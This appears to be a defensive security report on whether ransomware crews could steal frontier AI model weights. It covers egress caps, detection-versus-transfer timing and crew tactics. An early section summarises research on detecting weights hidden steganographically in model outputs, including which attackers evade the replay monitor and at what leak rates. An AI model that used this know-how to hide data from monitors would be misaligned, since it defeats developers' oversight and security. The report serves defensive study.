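A server that runs a model for customers has to send them text, so an intruder who controlled it could hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a form of steganography. Filters that look for strange characters or improbable sentences are easy to run, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past them. They propose checking whether the model would have produced the text.

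A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore make almost the same choices. The company replays requests on this second server, which it trusts and keeps isolated, and compares the results with what the first server sent. A model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one, so the check takes less compute than generating the answer again.

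The comparison is never perfect because tiny rounding differences between chips sometimes change which token scores highest, so even an honest server produces mismatches. The method therefore has to estimate whether each mismatch could plausibly be accidental.

Rinberg and colleagues tested their version on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check would leave an attacker less than 0.5% of the capacity to hide data, making the theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, leaking a one-terabyte model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

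The paper is less clear about its false-alarm rate, which the abstract puts below 10⁻² (one in a hundred) and the list of contributions puts at 10⁻² percent (one in ten thousand). For a service that produces billions of tokens, that difference could determine whether the check is usable. The scheme also requires a trustworthy second server, and it doesn't cover a model whose intended behaviour includes giving away its own weights.

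Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a workshop paper from October, look at how to turn such mismatches into an alarm. A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any one answer, but an alarm that reacts to single tokens will sooner or later go off on an honest server. Their monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

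1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, based on earlier answers. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and a clean one halves it. If 10% of answers are suspicious, as expected from an honest server, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise.

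The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. However long the monitor runs, an honest server has at most a one in 200 chance of triggering the alarm. Adding an equal chance that q was too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. They assumed two kinds of attacker, the weaker of which doesn't know the seed. The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm.

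The stronger attacker knows the seed and can make its changes look more like rounding errors, at the price of hiding less data. Against this attacker the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Streams caught within 250 answers, from the slowest leak tested to the fastest |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0%, 0%, 0% |

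The two models with poor results are both mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more of the mismatches that the monitor treats as suspicious. The paper acknowledges that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. A real service would produce 250 answers very quickly, so longer tests would better measure how long the stronger attacker could stay hidden.

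The paper also tested the 2025 method as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token the method rates dangerous. The alarm never detected the weaker attacker but went off on nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues never specified how to combine their token ratings over time, so these results don't refute their estimate of how much data an attacker could hide.

The monitor missed only very slow leaks. The fastest leak it missed entirely ran at roughly 0.03 bits per token, a rate at which a terabyte would take more than 250 trillion tokens to leak. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore consider the remaining risk greater for small secrets than for whole models. Their guarantee also holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those used to set up the monitor, and a busy company changes all three often.

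Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-authored both papers, so at least one frontier developer has taken part in the research. This doesn't establish that any company uses the method on its own customers' traffic.

### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic gave a fairly specific account of its safeguards in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale, which differs from RAND's security levels. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls covering an attack from first entry to final extraction. They included two-person approval for access to the weights, stricter change management, and a rule that only approved programs could run on employees' devices. Anthropic also said it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold the weights.

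Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That group includes a capable ransomware crew working alone, so Anthropic was claiming protection against roughly the kind of attacker considered here. A crew with an intelligence service's tools or informants would be harder to stop, and Anthropic made no comparable claim about states in the 2025 account.

That account is now out of date. Anthropic said at the time that it might change its measures, or switch them off for a model that turned out not to need them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs these protections, took effect on 8 July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite that began the current series, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever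 its competitors do. That commitment leaves the company free to replace individual controls. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap also includes preventing theft among its priorities, but the roadmap lists goals, which are weaker evidence than controls already in operation.

Outside scrutiny of these claims has grown, at least formally. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, and the first one under the new policy has an appendix on the security of its weights. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request external reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Reviewing a written report is a weaker check than attempting a break-in. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team to attempt one, and giving it the system's design and code, as well as employee credentials so that it can also test what an insider could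 do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to what a model can do. Such commitments set conditions for a company to meet, so they are weak evidence that a particular control, such as an egress limit, is running today. The more ambitious SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse its contents. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 implies that frontier developers have yet to build most of what the draft describes.

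## How long a terabyte takes to leave under different limits

The time a thief needs to copy a model depends on its size. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish that figure, so this section uses a public model, Mistral Large 4, as its example. A closed model of the same size would take just as long to copy. Mistral (2026) lists Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. The model uses only 52 billion of them for each token, but a complete copy includes them all and takes up about 1.05 terabytes (TB) at one byte per parameter, or 2.1 TB at two. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral has put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

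| Time to copy | Average rate for 1.05 TB | Average rate for 2.1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 290 Mbit/s | 580 Mbit/s |
| 14 days | 75 GB a day (7 Mbit/s) | 150 GB a day |
| 122 days | 8.6 GB a day (0.8 Mbit/s) | 17 GB a day |
| 400 days | 2.6 GB a day (0.24 Mbit/s) | 5.3 GB a day |

Eight hours represents a single night, and the three longer periods are based on reported lengths of real intrusions. None of these rates is high for a large company. A good home connection can carry 290 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and an ordinary video call uses more than the 400-day rate. On a network without an egress limit, the thief's main problem during the transfer is therefore that someone might notice and stop it.

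### What a cap of 1 GB a day does

If a company caps all outgoing data at 1 GB a day, copying 1.05 TB takes about 1,050 days, or nearly three years, even if the thief gets the whole allowance. If legitimate work uses 80% of it, the copy takes more than 14 years. A thief who took more than the unused share would start to block that work, and employees would probably complain before the security team saw anything unusual.

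The cap also applies to the company's own transfers, so sending the model to a second site over the same connection would take three years too. That is why the SL5 draft has companies move large files on encrypted disks. A crew working from abroad can't easily reach those disks, but a dishonest employee might.

Whether a limit of 1 GB a day is practical depends on how many people use the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages of 500 words a day. That is roughly 30 kilobytes, so 1 GB would be enough for about 33,000 users. This is plenty for a model that only the developer's staff use, but far too little for a popular chatbot. A service with a million such users would send out 30 GB a day, and a limit set at that level would let an attacker copy out the whole model in 35 days. Speech would require a higher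 limit, because half an hour of compressed audio takes up several megabytes, more than a hundred times as much as the ten pages.

Text generally compresses better than weights do, so a defender who compresses the answers can set a tighter limit without giving users less, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. If ordinary compression cuts text to a third of its size, the service with a million users needs only 10 GB a day, and the theft takes 105 days instead of 35. With stronger methods that cut text to a tenth, it needs 3 GB a day and the theft takes 350 days.

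The same paper suggests putting the strictest limits on the most capable models and letting weaker models handle most of the text. A company could then keep a tight cap on the model it most wants to protect while still serving the public. Rinberg and colleagues note that this helps little if the theft of the weaker models would also be too dangerous.

### The race between the transfer and the response

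Once the transfer has started, a fast theft succeeds if

transfer time < time to detect + time to cut the connection

Detection time runs from the start of the transfer until somebody recognises it as a theft, which may be long after the first automated alert. The time to cut the connection includes the time spent deciding whether to cut it. That decision is harder for a company with paying customers, because acting on a false alarm could take its product offline. Companies can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance who may cut the connection and on what evidence.

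Suppose an intruder on an uncapped network starts copying a terabyte of model weights at 10 p.m. At 290 Mbit/s, the copy finishes at 6 a.m. Software raises an alert at midnight, but nobody looks at it until 8 a.m., and staff cut the connection at 9 a.m., three hours after the copy has finished. Detection takes ten hours and the response takes one. The company loses the model even though the intruder does nothing to hide the transfer and the alert works.

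If a night team had seen the alert at midnight and cut the connection by 2 a.m., the thief would have had only half the files. A team that reliably responds within four hours can stop the copy before it finishes, as long as the network's outbound connections can carry no more than 580 Mbit/s in total. At 10 Gbit/s, a common speed in a data centre, the copy would take 14 minutes, which is too little time to expect a human team to respond.

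A fast enough transfer can therefore succeed without stealth, but the intruder must first find the weights and get permission to read them without being caught, which may take far longer than the copying. If defenders notice the intruder at that stage, the time to detect is effectively zero, and the intruder has only as long as defenders take to cut the connection.

Under a cap of 1 GB a day, the same intruder would get about a third of a gigabyte in eight hours, or 0.03% of the model. If the company took a week to read the alert and another week to act on it, it would lose only 1.3%. An intruder who stayed unnoticed for 122 days would have 12% of the files, and one who lasted 400 days would have 38%.

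A full copy would also take 1,050 days, far longer than any operation RAND describes below OC5. But RAND's limits measure effort, and a slow transfer might need little work once it is running, so a long theft is not strictly impossible for a smaller group. The group would mainly have to keep its access and avoid attention for nearly three years.

*Aggressive Compression* includes a simple model of that risk. It assumes that the defender has the same probability p of detecting the theft each day, so the chance that a theft lasting T days is never detected is

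(1 − p)^T

The table applies this formula to two invented values of p:

| Length of transfer | Chance of finishing undetected if p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 14 days | 87% | 99% |
| 122 days | 29% | 89% |
| 400 days | 2% | 67% |
| 1,050 days | Under 0.01% | 35% |

Assuming a constant p makes fast thefts look safer for the thief than they are, since a terabyte leaving overnight is much more conspicuous than a few gigabytes a day. The results for long transfers are more informative. With a 1% chance of detection each day, a cap of 1 GB a day makes success extremely unlikely. With a 0.1% chance, about one thief in three would still finish, so a cap gives poor monitoring more time to work but doesn't replace it. Thiergart and colleagues also call for "bandwidth accounting", a record of how much data leaves. Under a tight cap, even a small unexplained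 share of the allowance should stand out in that record.

A thief who finished after 1,050 days would have an old model. If training costs fell at the rate Ord cites, a model that cost $200 million to train would by then cost less than $4 million to match. A client could train its own for less than it would plausibly pay the crew.

A model version can become outdated within weeks. Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, then trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. Someone who had started copying the preview weights at 8.6 GB a day would have had less than a fifth of them when the better version came out.

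### Why a cap needs a margin

The calculations so far assume that a thief has to move the full 1.05 TB. A January 2026 paper, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, finds that weights can be compressed further than previously assumed, though it tested mostly small models. Limits therefore need to be tighter than these calculations suggest.

Even versions made for ordinary use vary a lot in size. At four bits each, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters would take up 525 GB, but Lautier puts the actual four-bit version at about 610 GB, probably because some of its numbers are stored at higher precision. Other versions are as small as 233 GB, though Lautier notes that nobody has publicly measured how much quality they lose. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, which may be much smaller than any file the company stores.

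RAND's advice to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one is a reasonable starting point. The table shows what this does to several limits:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1.05 TB | Time to move a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GB a day, as a busy public service might need | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 1 GB a day | 1,050 days | 105 days |
| RAND's SL5 example, 50 GB a month | 21 months | 2 months |
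| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights' size a year | 20 years | 2 years |

With this margin, a cap of 1 GB a day looks less safe, because an intruder who went unnoticed for 122 days could finish the theft. The company would have to lower the cap to 0.1 GB a day to get its 1,050 days back. At 30 kilobytes per person, 0.1 GB is still enough for about 3,300 people, or 10,000 with ordinary compression. A developer could probably accept that limit for a model that only its own researchers use. RAND's SL5 example looks weak in the table, but it relies less on the cap because people also review what leaves.

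For the public service, the margin matters little in practice. A good security team might need more than five hours to stop a theft, and two days might be enough, but in either case the company must recognise the theft quickly.

### What crews' terabyte hauls prove

Ransomware crews have claimed to have taken a terabyte or more, about the size of the model in this example, from a single victim. If such claims are accurate, crews can already collect and send that much data. But the victims were ordinary organisations, which rarely have a hard cap on outgoing data, so the claimed thefts resemble the uncapped example. They are a good reason to worry about a developer that relies on alerts alone, or a supplier that runs the model for other companies on a less protected network.

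They are much weaker evidence about a developer with a tight cap. A crew that spent two weeks copying files at 1 GB a day would leave with 14 GB. That could hold many thousands of contracts, emails and personnel records, easily enough to extort a company, but it would be only 1.3% of the model.

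## How ransomware crews work, from entry to ransom note

Ransomware crews rarely plan to stay in a network for as long as a tight egress limit would require. The best public evidence on their pace comes from firms that investigate break-ins for the victims. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such work in 2025 by Mandiant, which Google owns. Ransomware accounted for 13% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's figures cover only break-ins that somebody discovered, so they leave out the intruders who hid best.

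One case from 2025 included most of the usual stages. A group that Mandiant calls UNC1543 infected a computer with FAKEUPDATES, a small program that fetches other malware. About 70 minutes later, a second group, UNC2165, started working in the network by hand. It then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed RansomHub ransomware on Windows machines and the servers that manage virtual machines. UNC2165 overlaps heavily with EvilCorp, the gang that the NCSC described as having offices and sick pay.

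Crews skip some stages and change the order of others, but a full intrusion looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What defenders can notice | Would a silent theft of weights need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Malware alerts, strange calls from "IT staff" | Yes |
| Spread to administrator accounts | Searches across the network, new privileged accounts | Yes, unless the first account can already read the weights |
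| Bulk copying | Unusual amounts of outgoing data | Yes |
| Destruction of backups | Mass deletions, failed backup jobs | No |
| Encryption | Systems stop working | No |
| Contact with the victim | A ransom note, then calls and threats | No |

The three stages that a covert theft could skip are also the most noticeable. Whether a crew could steal weights for a state therefore depends mostly on how well it avoids detection during the first three.

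### Entry

Many crews get their access from a partner. Among ransomware cases in 2025, an earlier break-in was the most common way in, at 30%, twice the share in 2024. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations overall, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the partner's first infection and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because partners now often install the second group's malware during the first infection instead of selling access on criminal markets. The second group may not use its access immediately, as the 70-minute gap in the UNC2165 case shows.

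Partners often use noisy methods, such as malicious advertisements and fake browser updates, that reach many organisations at once and set off alerts that security teams tend to rank as minor. Mandiant advises teams to treat these alerts as urgent, because cleaning one infected machine is much easier than recovering from the attack that follows. Partners can accept being caught in some places because they have plenty of other targets, but a thief who needs one particular AI company has no alternative, and a failed attempt may put that company on guard.

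The ransomware group The Gentlemen grew from 40 victims in the last quarter of 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the security company Check Point in ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report* (2026). The group already had access to many networks and could attack them whenever it liked. Check Point's Lorna Hardie adds that attackers now often choose targets they already have access to over the most profitable ones. This access would help a state client only if it happened to include the developer whose weights the state wanted, or a supplier with a copy of them.

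Other crews trick employees into letting them in. *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Zscaler on one common approach. The crew floods an employee's inbox with spam, then calls on Microsoft Teams, posing as IT staff who can fix the problem, and persuades the employee to grant remote access. This is conspicuous because the employee has spoken to the intruder and may tell someone. But a crew that fails with one employee can call somebody at another company. In one month of a single group's activity, Zscaler found 351 victims at 334 organisations, barely more than one person at each.

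Of those 351 people, 62% were managers or more senior, and about three-quarters worked in finance, sales, operations, human resources or marketing. They are good targets for extortion because they handle payments and customer records. Few people in these jobs would be in the small group of staff who can read a frontier model's weights, so a crew after the weights would have to choose its targets differently.

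Some crews get in much more quietly. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly review by a company that helps extortion victims respond, describes intruders who log in with stolen passwords, through reset accounts or through a supplier's access. This can look like normal work to the victim. The best crews probably resemble spies most closely at this stage.

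Coveware also reports that the Silent Ransom group, which steals from law firms, has sent people posing as IT staff into offices. Most crews work from abroad, but an extortion crew can evidently get someone into a building, so developers shouldn't assume that encrypted disks are out of physical reach. Still, a data centre that admits only vetted staff in pairs is much harder to enter than a law office.

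### Spread to administrator accounts

A crew rarely finds everything it wants on the first machine it controls, so it explores the network and collects passwords until it has administrator privileges. Coveware saw intruders moving between machines in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and exploring the network in 52%. Intruders mostly use the same remote-access tools as the victim's own IT staff, so a single login may look ordinary. One account searching many file servers stands out more, and Coveware advises defenders to treat such searches as a sign that theft or encryption may be close.

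Mandiant's ransomware cases also include steps that a spy would want to avoid. Some crews created administrator accounts that were exempt from multi-factor authentication, the extra proof of identity that a login normally requires. Others took dozens of passwords to powerful accounts in one session, then forced password changes that locked the defenders out of their own emergency accounts. A lockout alerts the defenders, but a crew that is about to encrypt the network needs to stay ahead of them only briefly, so locking them out matters more to it than secrecy.

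By contrast, espionage groups in the same investigations preferred ordinary accounts to custom malware and often worked from network equipment that cannot run standard security software. Some also cleared logs and disguised changes to files, which made it nearly impossible to work out what they had taken. Ransomware crews disguise their activity too, but usually need to do so for a much shorter time. Coveware found signs of such disguise in 43% of its cases in the last quarter of 2025.

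At many companies, an intruder who controls the central system for user accounts controls almost everything else. Mandiant recommends breaking this link by giving backup and virtualisation systems their own accounts. RAND's recommendation to keep weights on separate machines has a similar effect. If a developer has done this well, a crew could complete its usual attack and still be unable to read the weights. It would then need a second, more specialised intrusion, which would be harder because of the attention the first had drawn.

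### Bulk copying

Nearly every crew now copies data. Coveware confirmed theft in 94% of incidents in the last quarter of 2025, although its investigators directly observed the copying in only 61%. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* attributes the gap partly to quieter and faster methods and partly to theft from online services, where victims have fewer records of what happened. Crews often send files through well-known cloud storage and file-transfer services, so the destination of the traffic may not look suspicious, though the amount still can.

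Theft can also begin soon after entry. Unit 42 describes a case in which intruders began copying data 39 seconds after entry, and says that intruders using AI have done so in as little as 25 minutes. Nearly half of victims lose data before they detect the intrusion, according to *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The ten ransomware groups that leaked the most data stole about 896 terabytes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Zscaler's *ThreatLabz Ransomware Report*. Zscaler's *Ransomware Surges as Attempts Spike 146% Amid Aggressive Extortion Tactics* (2025) gave the figure for a year earlier as 238 terabytes. Leak sites listed 7,366 victims in the later period, 3% fewer than before. The ten groups attacked only some of these victims, so their average must be higher than the roughly 120 gigabytes per victim found by dividing 896 terabytes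 among all 7,366. Several groups averaged more than a terabyte per victim.

Zscaler, a security vendor, compiled these figures from criminals' own claims. Crews have reason to exaggerate what they hold, and Zscaler sells protection against them. Leak sites also tend to omit victims who paid, so the true total could be higher or lower. Zscaler does not establish why the volume grew so much, but suggests better tools, more efficient operations and a change in targets.

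Even if the totals are right, they are better evidence that crews have bandwidth and storage than that they can copy data unnoticed. Crews can risk copying fast because they can stop when an alarm goes off and still have something to sell, unlike a thief who needs a complete model.

### Backups, encryption and the ransom note

Crews destroy backups because a victim that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. In one of Mandiant's cases, the attackers wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. The data-security company Rubrik found traces of 21% of known ransomware groups in its customers' backup systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026). Those groups carried out 62% of publicly reported attacks, so destroying backups is common among the busiest crews.

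Deleting backups is likely to set off alarms, and a crew working for a state would not need to do it. But crews' experience in finding backups matters, because a backup of the weights may be the kind of less secure second copy that RAND warns about.

Crews intend victims to notice the encryption. They have already copied the files, so they lose nothing by revealing themselves, and they want the victim to feel the damage. They increasingly attack the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, because encrypting its storage stops all those machines at once. Coveware found encryption in 68% of its cases in the last quarter of 2025.

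Then the crew makes contact, usually through a note with instructions for negotiating. If the victim doesn't respond, some crews escalate. Unit 42 describes groups that flood the victim's websites with traffic, tip off journalists or make false emergency calls that send police to employees. Crews also exploit disclosure rules, such as the EU's requirement to report certain data breaches within 72 hours, because a deadline pushes the victim to negotiate before it knows what it has lost. These tactics all bring in more outsiders, including the police and investigators that a state client would most want to avoid.

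### Why short dwell times mislead

The median dwell time across Mandiant's investigations was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access to a network, averaged 393 days. Set side by side, these numbers seem to show that criminals are bad at hiding and spies are good at it. However, dwell time is whichever of two periods is shorter:

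dwell time = min(time until someone finds the intruder, time until the intruder reveals itself)

Suppose a company's defenders would take 60 days to find any intruder. A spy who never makes contact has a dwell time of 60 days. A ransomware crew that hides just as well but sends a ransom note on day five has a dwell time of five days, because it revealed itself when it wanted its money.

The criminals told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all its investigations. Because the crew revealed itself in those cases, the dwell time is only a minimum for how long it could have stayed hidden. Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 41% of ransomware cases, and outsiders such as the police or a security company told them in 15%. These cases are better evidence of whether crews get caught, but weaker than they seem, because the 41% may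 include victims that found their files encrypted before they read the ransom note.

The comparison with espionage has other problems. The 14-day median covers all intrusions, including espionage, rather than ransomware alone. The BRICKSTORM figure is an average for a single tool, and a few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median. Undetected spies don't appear in the data, so the real figures for espionage are probably higher.

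Mandiant's data on North Korean IT workers suggest that motive strongly affects how long intruders stay hidden. These workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and they also had a median dwell time of 122 days. Several lasted more than a year. They earn a salary for as long as the deception lasts, whereas a ransomware crew makes nothing until it reveals itself. The workers don't have to break in, so they are poor evidence of what a crew's hackers could do, but they do show that people who want money can stay hidden for months when doing so earns them more.

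We therefore can't infer from short dwell times whether a crew could last longer than two weeks, or whether it could last 400 days if somebody paid it to, so we shouldn't apply the two-week figure to a theft under a tight egress limit. Cases in which criminals had a reason to stay hidden, such as Clop's long campaigns, are more informative.

### The falling return on extortion

Fewer victims seem to be paying ransoms, which could make other work more attractive to ransomware crews. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that 28% of victims paid in 2025, down from 62.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022 (TechRadar, *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*). Among Coveware's clients, 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025 (TechRadar, *The end of ransomware?*) and about 20% in the fourth. The insurer Coalition (2026) reports that 86% of businesses refused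 to pay in 2025.

Other counts don't show the same fall. Among victims counted by the security consultancy S-RM, the share who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the share at 48% among victims whose data the attackers encrypted, close to its average for the past four years. Estimates for 2024 range from 14% to 62.8%, so these companies are counting different victims. The share who pay has probably fallen since 2022, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

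Payment rates for stolen data have probably fallen furthest. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of Clop's victims paid after the group stole data through Accellion's file-transfer product in 2021. When Clop did the same through a product called MOVEit in 2023, about 2.5% paid. In a similar campaign in 2024, Coveware recorded no payments. These are estimates from one company's cases. A low rate also doesn't always mean a low income. MOVEit affected 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, so 2.5% would be 50 to 75 payments, perhaps more than Clop got from the hundred or so victims of the Accellion theft.

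Victims have good reasons not to pay. Paying doesn't remove the duty to report a breach, and nobody can check that a crew has deleted the files. When police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found data that the group had promised victims it would delete. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which named several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the crew had stolen data without encrypting anything.

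Some crews still make a lot of money from extortion. Hinton reports that Zscaler and the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs found 760 ransom payments between April 2025 and March 2026, worth $327.8 million. The average payment was about $432,000 and the median about $155,000. Akira, one of the largest groups, received $73 million. The true total is also uncertain, since Chainalysis estimated payments of $820 million for 2025, more than twice as much, even though the two periods overlap by nine months.

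A state's offer is more likely to tempt a small crew than one of the groups with the most experience and resources. The crew in the earlier pricing example would make $4 million on average, which is about three weeks' income for Akira. Akira would have little reason to spend months on one risky target for that sum. A small crew would need about nine average payments to earn that much. If one victim in five pays, it would have to attack around 46 organisations, and probably more, because a few very large payments pull up the average.

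Coveware expects crews to respond to lower returns by going back to encryption, cutting costs or finding other ways to make money from their access. Working for governments would be one such way, though Coveware does not mention it. Lower returns make crews more willing to consider this work but do not improve their ability to do it.

### Does data-theft extortion resemble espionage?

A crew that steals data without encrypting anything looks more like a spy than a traditional ransomware crew does, and there is evidence that more crews now work this way. Rubrik examined 2,931 public incidents from 2026 whose descriptions included the extortion method. It found data theft in 67%, encryption in 45% and both in 13%, which implies that about 54% involved theft alone. Coveware describes a decisive shift towards extortion by data theft alone in the third quarter of 2026.

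Other sources suggest that encryption remains central. Coalition found both theft and encryption in 70% of its ransomware claims in 2025. Black Kite, a cyber-risk assessment company, concluded that encryption was still the main way to put pressure on victims, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Sophos found that attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. Public descriptions of an incident may also leave out encryption, which would inflate Rubrik's figure for theft alone. Crews have probably moved towards pure data theft overall, but many still encrypt data. Coveware thinks some may go back to encryption because so few victims pay for stolen data.

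Unit 42 gives four reasons for the change: victims can restore their systems more easily, security software stops more encryption attempts, thieves can copy data faster, and fines and lawsuits make a leak more costly to the victim. A crew responding to these pressures wants an easier way to get paid, and has no more reason than before to stay hidden once it has the files.

Mandiant's figures also suggest that these crews still notify their victims. Criminals notified the victim in 14% of all investigations. If ransomware made up 13% of investigations and criminals notified the victim in 44% of those, ransomware accounts for only about 6 of those 14 percentage points. The other 8 or so must come from cases that Mandiant doesn't class as ransomware, most of them presumably extortion over stolen data.

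A crew that skips encryption can more easily keep the theft secret until the copy is complete, because it doesn't have to attack backups or lock out administrators. If the network doesn't limit outbound data, a quiet entry and one fast transfer might be enough for a client that can tolerate discovery afterwards.

A tight limit mostly removes this advantage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminals who aim for immediate impact with spies who aim to stay as long as possible. Data-theft crews fit the criminal pattern because they avoid detection by finishing quickly. If a developer makes the transfer take months, these crews lose their main protection and have to stay hidden for a long time, which they have little practice doing.

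Data-theft crews have another weakness in their choice of targets. Many take customer records from online business software or files from an executive's laptop. Coveware's warning to law firms describes attacks that need only one senior partner and their computer. A frontier model's weights should not be in any of these places. Groups that still encrypt, including Akira and Qilin, have more practice at taking over hypervisors, backup systems and administrator accounts, which is closer to what stealing weights would require. Crews that only steal data may therefore be less suited to the job than some that encrypt.

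### How small a crew can be

The internal chats of The Gentlemen also leaked in 2026. According to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), they showed that a core team of roughly nine people ran one of the world's three largest ransomware operations. The team built its tools with help from AI and relied on a wider network of affiliates. RAND's OC3 class covers operations with up to ten experienced professionals, so the core team's size puts it near the top of that class.

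The similar headcounts mean less than they seem to, because RAND's ten people would spend months on one target, while The Gentlemen's nine support affiliates who attack many. The group had 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two a day, which is too many for the nine to have handled each intrusion themselves. The leak is good evidence that a few people can supply software and organise a large criminal business, but much weaker evidence that nine people could break into a frontier AI developer and stay there.

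A group's name is also a poor guide to who would do the work. Nine of the 15 groups with the most victims in Zscaler's latest count were new to the ranking, and Zscaler suggests police pressure, rebranding and affiliates changing groups as possible reasons. A state that hired The Gentlemen because of the group's record might get an affiliate who had joined the month before. The state would do better to choose the individual hackers, if it could identify them.

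Small teams can also be fragile. Coveware recalls a crew, probably Chinese, that disappeared for several weeks during a negotiation in early 2020 and later said the whole team had been ill. Coveware first dismissed this as an excuse, but came to think the team might have had Covid-19. A few weeks' delay matters little in a ransom negotiation, but intruders copying a model over several months need someone to maintain their access and respond if the defenders change something.

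A crew might also fail to keep a client's secrets. Two groups' internal chats leaked in 2026, and either leak could have exposed a government customer. Other criminals can also steal the data a crew has stolen. A group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, which reportedly paid to have them deleted. Another criminal group, which had samples of the data, had stolen it from Icarus and used it to extort Klue again, according to an interview with a Coveware specialist in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). A crew holding a copy of a frontier model would be a far more valuable target for other thieves, so the client's copy might not stay exclusive even if the crew kept its word.

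## Criminal groups that stayed hidden, for themselves or for a state

Some criminals have stayed inside networks for months, and a few for more than a year, because their income depended on waiting or because an intelligence service wanted them to. None of the cases below involved an AI model, but they are the best available evidence on whether a crew could steal weights slowly.

| Case | Who rewarded the intruders | Time inside before discovery | What they took | How it came out |
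|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbanak gang, banks, from 2013 | Nobody; they kept the stolen money | Two to four months per bank | Money, plus recordings of staff, passwords and documents | Cash machines paid out for no reason, and one bank noticed data going to China |
| GCMAN gang, a Russian bank | Nobody; they hoped to keep the money | About 18 months | Nothing they could keep | The bank noticed the transfers |
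| Clop, users of Oracle business software, 2025 | Victims who paid | Weeks, at most about two months | Company documents, total size unknown | Extortion emails |
| Yahoo, 2014–2016 | Russian intelligence officers, plus fraud on the side | About ten months before the main theft | Records of more than 500 million accounts | Yahoo's security team found out within days of the theft |
| EvilCorp, targets in NATO countries, before 2019 | Russian intelligence services | Not public | Not public | Investigations of the gang |
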